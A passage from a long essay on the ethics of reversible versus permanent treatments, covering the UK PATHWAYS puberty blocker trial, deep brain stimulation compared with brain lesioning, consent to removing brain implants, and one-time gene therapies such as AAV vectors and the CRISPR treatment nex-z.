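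In the United Kingdom, a review by the paediatrician Hilary Cass found very weak evidence for using blockers in this way. NHS England and NHS Scotland stopped prescribing them for this purpose in 2024, and the government banned private supply to under-18s. Cass recommended research, and NHS England and the government commissioned the PATHWAYS trial, led by King's College London. Wetherill (2026) reports in *Hilary Cass says Pathways trial crucial for children's health* that Cass has defended the trial by arguing that more children will come to harm without it.

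The fullest account of the trial is Chamberlain's (2026) judgment in *Bayswater Support Group v Health Research Authority & anr*, a case brought to stop it. Researchers plan to give puberty blockers to 226 children under 16. They will randomly assign half to start at once and the other half to start a year later, then compare the two groups over two years on quality of life, mental health, bone density and other measures. They will also follow 300 young people with gender incongruence who do not take blockers.

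Several of the consent arrangements resemble the replies to the objection about higher bars. Each child must have had gender incongruence for at least two years, and must still want the drug after receiving other care. Clinicians complete a checklist on consent and capacity over several sessions, some alone with the child. The child must agree, a parent must consent, and a national panel of specialists must give a second opinion. These steps slow the decision down, test understanding and bring in outside advice. They protect less against pressure created by the rules themselves. The NHS no longer prescribes blockers for gender incongruence outside research, so a child who badly wants them has little choice but to join the study.

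The medicines regulator, the MHRA, at first wanted each child's doctor to state that the child was likely to benefit. King's College London replied that no doctor could predict this and proposed "a reasonable prospect of benefit", which the regulator accepted. The weaker wording is more honest to families, but it also shows how little anyone can tell a child about whether the drug will help her. The chair of the ethics committee told the court that the committee had asked whether the likely risks were reversible, and had known that the long-term risks were not fully understood.

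Opponents argue that no arrangements could be enough. In Sugg's *NHS puberty blocker study sets minimum ages for trans young people*, the LGBT+ Conservatives, a political group, say that a young child cannot consent to a pathway that may end in infertility and loss of sexual function. The group treats puberty blockers as the first step towards hormones, whereas the ethics committee treated them as a separate decision because a participant would need a new assessment before starting hormones. Each view has a weakness. A child who agrees to blockers has not agreed to hormones, but the regulator recognised that many participants would take blockers to make a later transition easier.

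This became a practical problem in March 2026, when NHS England paused new prescriptions of those hormones for young people. The regulator worried that a child who started blockers at 11 might have to take them for seven years before getting hormones. In June it approved a modified plan. According to the MHRA's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial*, the changes include clearer rules for stopping the drug if it affects bone health or cognition, and more information about preserving fertility. Sugg gives the new minimum ages as 11 for trans boys and 12 for trans girls, although a senior official at the regulator had earlier suggested 14.

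On 31 July 2026 Chamberlain refused the claimants permission to continue their case. He was deciding whether the regulators had acted lawfully and rationally, and stressed that a court should not substitute its own view for theirs, so his ruling does not settle whether the effects of blockers are reversible. One of the claimants, James Esses, told Gay Express that the trial could lead children towards irreversible damage and that he would consult his lawyers about an appeal (*High Court Rejects Bid to Block PATHWAYS Puberty Blocker Trial In UK*). The Health Research Authority said in a statement carried by the Science Media Centre that the trial had all the approvals it needed to begin recruiting. Preparatory work was due to start on 1 August, and the judge expected no participant to receive the drug before November 2026.

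New Zealand's government issued regulations that banned new prescriptions of puberty blockers for gender dysphoria or gender incongruence, while leaving the drugs available for other conditions. On 21 October 2026 the High Court set the regulations aside, in La Hood's judgment in *Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa Inc v Minister of Health* (2026). The Otago Daily Times reports, in *Puberty blocker restrictions for gender-diverse youth overturned by High Court*, that the court saw a rational basis for restricting access for some young people, but found a complete ban on new patients disproportionate to the potential harm. In Feinberg's terms, a ban sets the standard for consent so high that no child could meet it, however long she had thought about the choice and however well she understood it.

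The British trial may show whether starting a year earlier helps or harms children over two years, but learning what they think of the choice as adults will take far longer. The MHRA advised the researchers that they might need to follow participants for up to 20 years, when someone who joined at 11 would be 31, to check fertility, sexual function, bone health and brain development.

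## Brain stimulation compared with destroying tissue

Surgeons can treat tremor and some psychiatric disorders either by stimulating a small region of the brain or by destroying it. Both operations can target the same tissue, so they resemble the two imagined treatments for one illness, only one of which a doctor could stop. Both also have a long record, so researchers can check some of the arguments about reversibility against what happened to patients. Hariz and Amadio (2015), in *The New Era of Neuromodulation*, date modern deep brain stimulation to a 1987 paper on tremor in Parkinson's disease. They report that more than 120,000 people had received it by the time they wrote, most of them for Parkinson's disease, tremor or dystonia.

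### How the operations work

To treat tremor, surgeons usually target the ventral intermediate nucleus of the thalamus, a relay in the circuit that coordinates movement. Abnormal rhythms in this circuit make the hands shake. In deep brain stimulation, the surgeon passes an electrode through a hole in the skull to this nucleus and connects it to a battery-powered pulse generator under the skin of the torso. The current disrupts the abnormal rhythms. Doctors can later adjust the strength of the current and change which part of the electrode delivers it, so they can often reduce a side effect without losing all of the benefit.

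Lesioning interrupts the same circuit by killing tissue. Lesioning the thalamus is called a thalamotomy. In the older method, the surgeon heats the tip of a probe to kill the tissue. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Tremor*, the surgeon can first send a current through the probe to see whether the tremor stops and whether side effects appear.

A newer method, focused ultrasound, needs no incision. Sound waves pass through the skull and heat the point where they meet. The FDA approved the method in 2016 for essential tremor, a common disorder that makes the hands shake during movement. *Unilateral magnetic resonance-guided focused ultrasound for medication-refractory essential tremor* (Ghanouni, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes how surgeons warm the target gradually, examine the patient after each pulse and adjust their aim before they destroy any tissue.

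| | DBS | Heated probe | Focused ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| How surgeons reach the target | Electrode through a hole in the skull | Probe through a hole in the skull | Sound waves through the intact skull |
| How long the patient can try it | As long as she can stop safely | Briefly, during the operation | Briefly, during the operation |
| What doctors can do if the result is poor | Adjust or stop the current | Destroy more tissue or add DBS | Destroy more tissue or add DBS |
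| What needs maintenance | Battery, wires and settings | Nothing | Nothing |

Pugh claims that a lesion commits a patient to a new state before she knows what it is like. This is a little too strong for tremor, because the patient can find out on the operating table whether her hand stops shaking and whether her speech slurs. Slower changes, such as her mood sinking over the following month, can't be detected there, and these are mostly what psychiatric patients need to know about.

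### What the comparisons found

*A comparison of continuous thalamic stimulation and thalamotomy* (Schuurman, Bosch and colleagues, 2000) reports a randomised trial in people with severe tremor. The researchers treated 34 patients with DBS of the thalamus and 34 with thalamotomy. Forty-five had Parkinson's disease, 13 had essential tremor and 10 had multiple sclerosis. The main measure was a 0-to-60 index of everyday functioning.

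After six months, the DBS group scored 4.4 points higher than the thalamotomy group. In *Long‐term follow‐up of thalamic stimulation versus thalamotomy for tremor suppression*, Schuurman, Bosch and colleagues (2008) reported a gap of 3.3 points after two years, which could be due to chance, and 4.0 points after five years (margin of error 0.3 to 7.7). They could assess only 48 of the patients at five years.

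The two treatments suppressed tremor equally well, but thalamotomy caused more neurological side effects, which probably explains much of the gap in everyday functioning. If so, doctors' ability to turn DBS down slightly may have helped patients more than the ability to stop it, because a small adjustment can relieve a side effect while still controlling the tremor.

DBS also had disadvantages in the trial. The equipment caused six complications, and stimulation became less effective over time in half of the patients with essential tremor or multiple sclerosis. The advantage of DBS, four points out of 60, was also modest, and some patients might reasonably give it up to avoid looking after a device.

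Focused ultrasound may have changed this comparison because it destroys tissue without opening the skull. *Deep brain stimulation and magnetic resonance–guided focused ultrasound for essential tremor* (Sabet, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) combined five studies with 271 DBS patients and 192 ultrasound patients. DBS improved the total tremor score by about 5 points more than ultrasound, from an average starting score of roughly 58. Numbness or tingling was between four and five times as common after ultrasound, and unsteady walking was nearly three times as common. The share of patients with any side effect was similar in both groups.

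These results are weaker evidence than Schuurman's trial. All five studies were retrospective, and none assigned patients to treatments at random. Surgeons had also often treated both sides of the brain with DBS but usually only one side with ultrasound, and each side controls the opposite hand. Sabet and colleagues think this probably explains part of DBS's advantage. The one study in which every patient had treatment on both sides found the methods about equally effective, but it included only 41 people.

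Surgeons have been reluctant to destroy tissue on both sides of the brain. *Safety and Efficacy of Staged, Bilateral Focused Ultrasound Thalamotomy in Essential Tremor* (2024) reports that the older operations carried unacceptable risks when surgeons did this, and that DBS replaced them. In this trial, 51 people had ultrasound treatment on their second side. Their average tremor score fell from 17.4 to 6.4 after three months, according to HealthDay's *MR-Guided Focused Ultrasound Thalamotomy Beneficial for Essential Tremor*. Twelve developed mild ataxia, a loss of coordination, and six still had it a year later. If the same problem occurred after DBS, a surgeon could try changing the settings.

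### A permanent lesion can have temporary effects

Ghanouni and colleagues followed 61 people after ultrasound was used to destroy tissue on one side of the brain. Tremor and hand function had improved by 62% after one year and by 52% after five. There were 121 side effects, all of which began within 30 days, and 73 had gone away by six months. The destroyed tissue did not grow back, but most of the side effects and some of the benefit went away.

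Many effects of a lesion are temporary even though the lesion is permanent, but nobody can control when they end, and some never do. Only 26 of the original 61 participants were still in the study after five years, and 14 of them still had side effects from the treatment. Most of these side effects were mild, but one person had two severe ones.

The side effects also appeared early, which would make the option to stop more valuable. If all the side effects of a thalamic lesion appear within a month, a patient with DBS at the same target would probably learn about similar problems while she could still safely turn the current down. The comparison is rough because a current and a lesion can cause different side effects.

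Patients who have had a lesion can sometimes still receive DBS later. *Outcomes of Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation After Magnetic Resonance‑Guided Focused Ultrasound Thalamotomy* (Zoana, Lotia and colleagues, 2026) describes eight patients who received DBS because their symptoms had returned or had never fully gone after a lesion. DBS can treat a tremor that the lesion failed to stop, but it cannot restore the destroyed tissue, so a patient whom the lesion left unsteady has far fewer options than one whose tremor came back.

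### What switching off does not undo

Hariz and Amadio complain that many people see deep brain stimulation (DBS) as reversible and almost harmless. Doctors who call DBS reversible usually mean that the current can be switched off, but a patient must have surgery to receive it. The operation can cause bleeding in the brain, which may do permanent damage before anyone turns the current on, and switching off the device does not undo a stroke.

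Devan Stahl and colleagues emphasised a subtler kind of damage. Post-mortem examinations of people who had DBS for movement disorders found a small amount of tissue damage, including scarring, from the electrodes and perhaps from years of stimulation. Pugh replies that many people have lived with such damage and that there is little evidence it made their lives worse. He concedes that this does not prove the damage is harmless.

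Other effects may persist after the current is turned off, as the benefit did in Ruge's patients with dystonia. Pugh is not troubled by that benefit, but if years of stimulation can cause lasting changes in the brain, some of them may be unwelcome. He mentions two people who developed epilepsy after DBS for chronic pain, and early evidence that some psychiatric effects in people treated for depression did not depend on the current.

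Stopping stimulation can also worsen mood or cause a fatal withdrawal crisis. Zrinzo and colleagues cite a report of a patient with dystonia who died after the stimulator's battery ran down, though nobody had decided to reverse the treatment.

Ruge's patients and the patient who died all had forms of dystonia. For some people with this condition, stopping the current left part of the benefit in place, and for at least one it was fatal. "Reversible" describes neither outcome well. A doctor who wants to know what would happen to a particular patient after ten years cannot safely switch her device off and wait.

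These findings do not refute Pugh's more modest claim about the short term. For several targets in the brain, doctors have seen that both benefits and side effects depend on the current. This evidence is strong enough to show that DBS is more reversible than a lesion at the start of treatment, when patients learn most about how it suits them. But Pugh notes that psychiatric disorders usually begin much earlier than the movement disorders that doctors have mostly treated with DBS. Someone who receives an implant at 25 may need it for fifty years, and most of the evidence that she could stop concerns the first few months or years.

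### Whether psychiatric stimulation needs special safeguards

Stahl and colleagues argued that because deep brain stimulation has irreversible effects, its psychiatric uses need the same legal safeguards as psychosurgery (brain surgery for mental illness). Those safeguards also have other purposes, so they could still be needed even if Pugh is right that many of the effects are reversible.

Psychosurgery's reputation comes largely from the mid-twentieth century, when the neurologist Walter Freeman promoted lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the frontal lobes, for large numbers of psychiatric patients. In 1977 a US national commission said that doctors should use psychosurgery only to treat individual patients, and recommended safeguards against using it for social or institutional control. Reversible brain stimulation carries the same danger, and a prison or hospital that wanted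 to control someone's behaviour might even prefer a device it could adjust. Hariz and Amadio recall proposals from the 1960s and early 1970s to improve social behaviour with brain stimulation, and quote a 2012 paper that suggested deep brain stimulation might be used "for shaping individual morality".

Calling a treatment reversible may also encourage doctors to offer it more widely. Hariz and Amadio quote the neurologist Joseph Friedman as saying in 2004 that reversible psychosurgery removes the worry about permanent harm but creates a larger one, because so many more people could have it. Suppose deep brain stimulation carries a third of the lesion's risk of permanent injury, but surgeons offer it to four times as many people. Each patient would take a smaller risk, but a third more people would be permanently injured. This might still be worthwhile if enough patients benefited. However,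 Hariz and Amadio reported in 2015 that in two recent randomised trials for depression, real stimulation had worked no better than sham stimulation.

Stahl and colleagues could therefore be wrong about reversibility and still be right about safeguards. International guidelines described by Hariz and Amadio already recommend much the same safeguards for DBS and lesion surgery: patients who have not responded to other treatments and have the capacity to consent, a team from several professions, long-term follow-up, and publication of both good and bad results. Pugh's argument gives a reason to add safeguards for lesions, such as a longer wait before surgery, but not to drop the shared ones for DBS.

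### Which treatment to study first in anorexia

Severe and enduring anorexia nervosa has the highest death rate of any mental disorder, according to Zrinzo and colleagues, and existing treatments often fail. In a 2018 paper, Pugh and three colleagues argued that researchers should prioritize DBS, and that lesioning for anorexia was "unethical at this stage of knowledge". They pointed out that a patient with DBS continues to take part in decisions about her treatment. This matters particularly in anorexia, because people who have it tend to value control highly.

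Zrinzo and colleagues replied that researchers should study both treatments and let informed patients choose. Surgeons can make a lesion under local anaesthetic, while DBS requires a general anaesthetic, which is riskier for a patient whose organs have been harmed by long starvation. DBS hardware can become infected or wear through the skin. DBS also leaves scars and a visible device on the torso, which may be especially distressing for someone already troubled by how her body looks. A patient whose symptoms would return or worsen without the current needs specialist care and new batteries for the rest of her life.

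Evidence from anorexia patients did not settle which treatment was safer. The largest study of deep brain stimulation included 16 people, some of whom had seizures, infections, faulty hardware or an air bubble in the bloodstream. The main lesioning study, from China, included 74 people. It reported disinhibition, memory loss and lethargy, but not how severe they were, and both sides agreed that its selection of patients fell short of Western guidelines. Zrinzo and colleagues therefore turned to evidence from obsessive compulsive disorder and depression, which surgeons have long treated with capsulotomy, a lesion in a bundle of nerve fibres deep in the brain. Tests of thinking and memory before and after capsulotomy often showed improvement or no significant change. These patients were not starving, so the results may not apply to anorexia.

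Direct comparisons were scarce for other psychiatric disorders too. Pugh wrote in 2019 that nobody had published one. Zrinzo and colleagues disagreed, citing a review that found capsulotomy had several advantages over DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the review compared results from separate studies, so the patients who had capsulotomy may have differed from those who had DBS even before treatment. Schuurman avoided this problem by assigning patients to treatments at random.

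A better argument for starting with DBS is that it lets researchers learn while destroying little tissue. They can compare a patient's condition with the current on and off, and Pugh adds that they can investigate different targets when nobody yet knows which part of the brain to treat. If the target is wrong, the first participants can usually stop stimulation. Surgeons could later make lesions only where stimulation had worked.

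Zrinzo and colleagues also cite a study of obsessive compulsive disorder in which DBS had failed in three patients, two of whom improved after surgeons made a lesion at the same target. The failure of DBS at a target therefore does not show that a lesion there would fail. Three patients are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows that researchers who studied only DBS could abandon a target where a lesion would have helped.

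The two sides also disagree about a patient with both anorexia and obsessive compulsive disorder, whose symptoms improved greatly after a capsulotomy. Three months after surgery the patient felt negative about having had it, but after a year felt very positive. Pugh and his colleagues counted the early regret as a reason against lesioning, and Zrinzo and colleagues called this reasoning bizarre. With DBS, the patient could have ended the treatment at three months and might have lost something they would later have valued. But the operation may itself have caused the later approval, as the treatment might for the novelist.

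A patient's control over stimulation is also more complicated in anorexia than in tremor. A patient with tremor who switches off her stimulator usually has a reason she would still accept the next day. Someone with anorexia might switch hers off because the treatment was making her gain weight, and fear of gaining weight is part of the illness. Her doctors would then have to judge whether the decision was her own or a result of the illness. A lesion would avoid this problem, but only because she could no longer do anything about the treatment.

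Zrinzo and colleagues argue that patients can exercise autonomy by making an irreversible commitment, so forbidding it to protect their control could be disrespectful. In their focus groups, some people with severe anorexia were positive about a trial of lesioning, some were interested in deep brain stimulation (DBS) and others wanted no surgery. Pugh and his colleagues had relied on the views of people who had already agreed to join a DBS trial and were more likely to favour DBS.

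Both groups had experience with the treatments they defended. Pugh's colleagues at Oxford had pioneered DBS for anorexia in the United Kingdom, while Zrinzo's group provided a national lesioning service for obsessive compulsive disorder and depression and had also run DBS trials. Reversibility is a good reason to prefer DBS when a target is new and the risks are otherwise similar. A trial of lesioning can still be ethical, particularly for patients who cannot safely have a general anaesthetic or cannot keep visiting a specialist clinic for the rest of their lives.

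### When someone else reverses the treatment

The case for DBS assumes that the patient decides whether to stop it, or at least that her doctors stop it for her sake. Neither was true for the participant Harris and Gilbert mention, who lost a brain stimulator against their own wishes when a trial ended.

The example of the experimental treatment shows how large such a loss could be. The treatment the patient could stop was worth +5.6 to her, compared with +1.2 for the permanent one. That assumed she would keep the benefit for life if it helped her. Suppose instead that the trial's sponsor removes the device after she has had only a fraction $f$ of those years. Ignoring the harm of the removal itself, the treatment is then worth

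$$0.6 \times 10f + 0.4 \times (-1) = 6f - 0.4.$$

This is less than 1.2 if $f$ is below about 0.27. Her ability to stop the treatment is therefore valuable only if other people don't stop it first. If the benefit would have lasted forty years and a sponsor removes the device within the first ten, the reversible treatment is worse for her than the permanent one, even though the permanent one has a 40% chance of causing lasting harm.

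A patient can also lose the use of a device without another operation. When Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implant, users still had the hardware in their eyes but could no longer rely on the company to maintain it. Zrinzo and colleagues ask who will replace the battery or repair a fault in a brain stimulator after a trial ends and its investigators move to other hospitals. Patients who would have a withdrawal crisis if stimulation stopped need an answer before they agree to the implant.

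### Consent to a later removal

Trials sometimes ask participants to agree in advance that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends. In *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, Zhao and Lin (2026) argue that this agreement should be only provisional. These interfaces read brain activity and turn it into commands or other output for a computer. In March 2026 China approved one, NEO, for people with paralysed hands. Zhao and Lin describe it as the first implanted interface any country has approved for routine clinical use.

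Whether consent is valid on the day of signing is a separate question from whether it still has authority years later. A participant may validly agree to the implant, the research and the planned removal. But she cannot yet know what living with the device will be like, and she may come to depend on it or feel that it is part of her. One user of an interface said that a robotic arm "became my arm". Another person, known as Patient R, had an implant that predicted her epileptic seizures and warned her to take medicine, but did not treat her directly. After it was removed against her will, she described it as a part of herself that nothing could replace.

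L. A. Paul's point about transformative experience supports part of this argument, but Zhao and Lin do not think it is enough, because many illnesses and operations also transform people. They think an implanted interface differs because it may become part of how someone acts, so removing it takes away an ability as well as a device. Their evidence is limited to a few cases and small interview studies, and they do not claim to know how often users come to feel that an interface is part of how they act.

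Removing a brain implant requires surgery, and surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, whatever she signed five years earlier. She can refuse even if she regards the device as a tool and has only become fond of being able to use it. Her attachment affects how badly removal would harm her, but she does not have to prove that the device has become part of her before she can refuse.

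Some xenotransplantation specialists want recipients of pig organs to make a Ulysses contract, but the case for binding those recipients depended on protecting other people from a virus. A brain implant poses no such danger, so a sponsor would need a different reason to hold her to a similar promise. Saving money on maintenance seems far too weak a reason to operate on someone against her will, and she can normally decide for herself whether to accept a risk to her own health.

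Zhao and Lin want researchers to ask participants about removal again at set points, including when they have learned to control the device and when the trial is about to end. They also want consent forms to separate leaving the study from having the device removed, so that a participant can stop providing data and keep her implant. When removal comes up, they propose that an ethics panel should work through five steps:

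1. Find out whether the participant depends on the device or feels that it is part of her.
2. Compare the medical risks of keeping it with the harm that removal would do.
3. Ask what she wants now, and give her time and support if she is unsure.
4. Check whether anyone can maintain it, including its battery and software, and who will be responsible.
5. Let her keep it if she wants to and if keeping it is safe and practical.

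The fourth step may decide most cases. A participant's right to refuse surgery does not give her a right to new batteries, and the researchers may have no money for them after the trial ends. Zhao and Lin also warn that payment rules can favour removal. China's Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implanted interface, but Zhao and Lin found no matching arrangement for people who keep theirs. They cite interviews with 44 researchers and participants in neural device trials, which found no clear standard for whether participants should keep their implants.

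Zhao and Lin say that removal should go ahead if keeping the device is unsafe or impractical. This is hard to reconcile with their view that a competent participant's present wishes deserve substantial weight. If nobody can maintain her implant, she may still prefer leaving it in, switched off, to having another brain operation. Doctors can tell her that this is unwise and offer to remove it later, but they still need her consent to take it out, even if there is no funding for the device.

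## Gene and cell therapies given once

Doctors cannot switch off most gene and cell therapies as they can a brain stimulator. The participant receives the whole treatment in one session, and it continues to act in her body even if she or her doctor later wants to stop it.

### Why nobody can take back the dose

Many gene therapies use an AAV vector, an adeno-associated virus whose own genes researchers have replaced with a therapeutic one. The virus's shell enters a cell and releases the new gene into the nucleus, where it usually stays separate from the cell's own DNA. The cell then makes the protein the gene codes for. Nerve cells rarely divide, so they may keep making it for decades. A growing child's liver cells divide without copying the added gene, so its effect can fade. Doctors cannot remove the gene from the cells that hold it, even if it isn't helping.

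Nex-z, an experimental treatment from the US company Intellia Therapeutics, uses CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, to change a gene the patient already has. According to NEJM Clinician, the treatment is RNA packed in a lipid nanoparticle, a tiny droplet of fat designed to enter liver cells. The RNA carries instructions for making a cutting enzyme and guides that enzyme to the right gene. The enzyme cuts the gene, the cell repairs the cut imperfectly, and the gene usually stops working. The cell soon breaks down the RNA and the enzyme, but it keeps the altered gene and passes it on when it divides. Unlike most medicines, nex-z therefore keeps working after the body has cleared it.

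*How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* (Kaemmerer, 2018) describes two early disasters. In 1999 a patient with an inherited liver disorder died from an inflammatory reaction to the virus that carried the new gene. Researchers later used a virus that inserts its gene into the chromosomes to treat nine children born without a working immune system. In some cells the insertion disrupted other genes, and four of the children developed leukaemia. Researchers had thought the chance of this was extremely small.

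Permanence mattered much more in the second case. The first patient reacted to the dose itself, as people occasionally do to ordinary drugs, and might have died even if the gene had stopped working a week later. The children developed leukaemia because altered cells stayed in their bodies and multiplied. Their treatment had finished long before, so doctors could not have stopped it to prevent the disease.

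### Missing a better version

An AAV therapy can limit a participant's later treatment options even if it never makes her ill. Her immune system responds to the therapy's viral shell as it would to an infection, by making antibodies against it. Those antibodies may block a later AAV therapy before it reaches her cells. *Crossing the finish line towards a disease-modifying treatment for Angelman syndrome* (Judson, Pereira de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) concludes that recipients cannot have a second, possibly better AAV therapy.

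Kaemmerer allows for exceptions. Doctors can treat a patient's second eye with the same gene therapy they used in the first. Some animal research suggests that a second dose to the brain may work if it is given at least 11 weeks after the first. Antibodies are therefore a bigger obstacle for some organs than for others, but a participant who needs a large dose into the bloodstream should assume that she will get only one.

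The first participants are likely to lose the most. Regulators may require researchers to start with a conservatively low dose, and Kaemmerer notes that people who receive it may then be unable to have the higher dose given to later participants. Suppose the low dose improves a patient's life by 1 point and the higher dose would have improved it by 6. If she can't have the higher dose, she loses 5 points even though nothing went wrong. A consent form that lists only side effects would omit this loss.

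Gene edits delivered in fat droplets may avoid the problem, because they do not carry a viral shell. In 2024 Intellia reported that it had given three people a larger second dose of nex-z after a low first dose, and that their levels of the target protein fell further. But no later treatment could restore the gene that the first dose had disabled. Freise (2025), in *Regulatory aspects of optogenetic research and therapy for retinitis pigmentosa*, warns that an irreversible genetic change may make participants ineligible for other treatments. He adds that people with a rare disease and no other options may accept more risk. They may also care little about losing access to a treatment that does not exist yet.

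Researchers have tried to make gene therapies that can be turned off. Kaemmerer describes a pilot study in which researchers gave a sheep a gene with marker sequences at both ends, then a second gene for an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between the markers. Production of the first gene's protein fell back to its original level. Researchers can also design a gene to work only while the patient takes a pill, but the versions available in 2018 still worked slightly without the pill, and the pill had side effects.

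A reliable switch would give a gene therapy what Pugh calls full-blooded reversibility. But it would not remove the antibodies, so a patient who switched off a disappointing therapy might still be unable to have the next one. If the switch were also delivered in an AAV shell, antibodies to the first dose might stop it from working.

### Angelman syndrome

For some diseases, researchers are developing both a permanent treatment and one that doctors can stop. One example is Angelman syndrome, which causes intellectual disability, seizures, poor coordination and a lack of speech. People with the syndrome have no working copy of the gene *UBE3A* from their mother. They have a copy from their father, but in nerve cells a long strand of RNA silences it.

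Antisense drugs are short strands of genetic material that bind to a chosen RNA. In Angelman syndrome, they lead the cell to destroy the RNA that silences the father's copy of the *UBE3A* gene, so that copy starts to work. Patients would need repeated injections for life, but doctors could adjust the dose. Judson and colleagues report that these drugs have reached phase 3 trials. An AAV vector could instead deliver a new copy of *UBE3A*, or a tool that permanently switches on the father's copy. The first trial of adding or editing the gene began only at the end of 2025.

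Besides being adjustable, antisense drugs reach more of the brain than natural AAV shells do. Companies are engineering shells that spread further, but a patient died in a trial of one made by Capsida Biotherapeutics. Judson and colleagues caution that the safety of such shells in monkeys may not predict their safety in people.

Trials of the antisense drugs may also make the permanent treatments safer. An added gene could make cells produce too much of its protein. A few people with Angelman syndrome have two silenced copies of the gene, both from their father, so an antisense drug could switch on both and raise the protein above its normal level. Researchers have begun to include these people in antisense trials. If the extra protein harms them, doctors can lower the dose or stop, and designers of AAV therapies will know about the danger before giving anyone a gene they cannot remove.

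This is a good reason to let the antisense trials run first, but waiting may make treatment less effective, since studies in mice suggest that treatment works best early in life. Nobody knows the corresponding age in children, partly because a mouse completes most of its early development in two or three weeks and the treatments take several days to reach full effect. People with Angelman syndrome show little sign of losing brain cells over time, so a child who waits may keep the capacity to improve, but she might still miss the years when her brain could best learn to speak.

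Researchers also do not know whether the brain needs the protein for life. If a child needs it only while her brain develops, a few years of antisense treatment could bring a lasting benefit, and a permanent gene therapy would add needless risk. But if she needs it permanently, the AAV therapy could spare her decades of injections.

### Transthyretin amyloidosis

Transthyretin is a protein made mainly by the liver. In transthyretin amyloidosis, it misfolds and builds up in the heart, the nerves or both, and the disease steadily worsens until it kills the patient. Some people inherit the disease and others develop it in old age. Patients can take stabilisers, which are pills that help the protein keep its shape, or silencers, which are injected drugs that destroy the RNA the liver uses to make it. If a patient stops taking a silencer, her liver gradually starts to make the protein again. Nex-z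 disables the gene for the protein, so the liver of a patient who receives it should never return to normal production.

The evidence on silencers in the heart form of the disease is mixed. Gardner (2026), in *AstraZeneca, Ionis data spark debate about RNA drugs’ impact*, reports that patients given vutrisiran in a trial lived longer and spent less time in hospital, and that regulators then approved the drug for this use. A larger trial tested eplontersen in 1,432 patients who were also receiving standard treatment. *Eplontersen Misses ATTR-CM End Point, Shows Less Functional Decline* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the rate of cardiovascular deaths and other events was 11% lower with the drug than with a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

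Eplontersen's effect may depend on what else patients were taking. Ionis Pharmaceuticals' *Update on CARDIO-TTRansform Phase 3 trial of eplontersen* reports that the rate was 29% lower among patients who took the drug without a stabiliser, and that the drug had no effect in those already on one. BioSpace's *‘Worse than expected’ Wainua data muddies water for TTR silencers* gives the rate in the second group as 14% higher than with a placebo. Results for parts of a trial are less reliable than the overall result. But if lowering transthyretin adds nothing for patients on stabilisers, lowering it permanently with nex-z would add nothing either, and those patients would take on the risks of an edit without any benefit.

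The American College of Cardiology's *Single-Dose Novel Nex-Z May Reduce Serum TTR Levels* (2024) describes a phase 1 trial of nex-z in 36 people with the heart form, whose median age was 78. On average, TTR in their blood had fallen by 89% after 28 days and by 90% after a year. Five had reactions to the infusion, one of them severe. Fourteen had serious adverse events, many of which could have come from their heart disease. After a year, 92% were in the same or a better class of heart failure. The trial had no control group, so nobody can tell how many would have stayed stable without the treatment.

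Two phase 3 trials followed. MAGNITUDE compares one infusion of nex-z with a placebo in about 1,200 people with the heart form, and MAGNITUDE-2 does the same in about 60 people with the inherited nerve form (Intellia Therapeutics, 2026). On 29 October 2025 the FDA halted both trials after blood tests showed a life-threatening liver injury in a MAGNITUDE participant, who died in November. BioSpace reports that the participant died of liver complications, while the company blamed "complicating comorbidities" at the time (*Intellia finds genetic suspect for liver safety signals with ATTR gene therapy*, 2026).

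The FDA let MAGNITUDE-2 resume in January 2026 and MAGNITUDE in March. Researchers now test participants' livers more often, have guidance on giving steroids if liver enzymes rise soon after the dose, and exclude people with certain liver problems. MAGNITUDE also excludes people whose heart disease was recently unstable or whose hearts pump very weakly.

In August 2026 Intellia announced that the five worst rises in liver enzymes had occurred in people with one version of an HLA gene. HLA genes help the immune system distinguish the body's own cells from invaders. Most people with this version had no worrying rise, so excluding everyone who has it would turn away many people the treatment might not harm. But patients considering the trial can now learn something about their own risk that nobody could have told the participant who died.

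Intellia Therapeutics reported that by 5 November 2026 MAGNITUDE-2 had recruited all its participants, MAGNITUDE was still recruiting, and investigators were receiving participants' HLA results. Later that month, the company was due to present up to four years of follow-up from its earlier trial in the nerve form of the disease. It describes the reduction in transthyretin as "potentially lifelong", but nobody has yet observed the effect over the decades that a patient treated at 45 could live.

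### When patients already have a treatment they can stop

An existing treatment changes what a patient gives up by joining a trial of a permanent one. In the earlier example, the permanent treatment was worth +1.2 to a patient whose untreated condition was worth −8, so it improved her prospects by 9.2 points. If a drug she can stop has already raised her condition to +2, the same permanent treatment, with the same risks, would leave her 0.8 points worse off on average, which gives her a reason to refuse it.

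Her ethics committee should make the same comparison. A trial of a permanent treatment is hardest to justify when the existing drug works well, the disease progresses slowly and the participants are young. It is easier to justify for patients the drug does not help enough. John Berk, an amyloidosis specialist whom Intellia Therapeutics quotes, says many people with the nerve form keep getting worse on the available drugs.

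| | Antisense drugs for Angelman syndrome | AAV therapy for Angelman syndrome | Silencers for transthyretin amyloidosis | Nex-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do patients have it? | Repeatedly, perhaps for life | Once | Repeatedly, for life | Once |
| Can doctors reduce the effect later? | Yes | No | Yes, as the last dose wears off | No |
| Could it prevent a later treatment? | Unlikely | Yes, another AAV therapy | Unlikely | Not a second dose of nex-z, on early evidence |
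| How far had testing got by late 2026? | Phase 3 | Phase 1/2 | Vutrisiran approved; eplontersen missed its main goal in the heart form | Phase 3 |

Permanence also has advantages. Patients in the eplontersen trial had an injection every four weeks, or 13 a year. Someone who started at 45 and continued to 75 would need 390 injections, and her disease could advance whenever she lost her insurance or couldn't reach a clinic. After a single successful edit, she would keep the benefit even if she lost access to care.

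Lonvo-z, another Intellia treatment, is a one-time CRISPR treatment for hereditary angioedema, which causes sudden and sometimes dangerous swelling. Maddox (2026), in *Intellia touts ‘paradigm-shifting’ phase 3 data for one-time HAE treatment*, reports that it met its main and secondary goals in a phase 3 trial. The FDA is due to decide on it by 10 March 2027. If the agency approves it, lonvo-z will be the first marketed CRISPR treatment that edits cells inside the body. Patients who already control their swelling with regular medicine will then have to decide whether no longer needing that medicine is worth an edit they cannot reverse.

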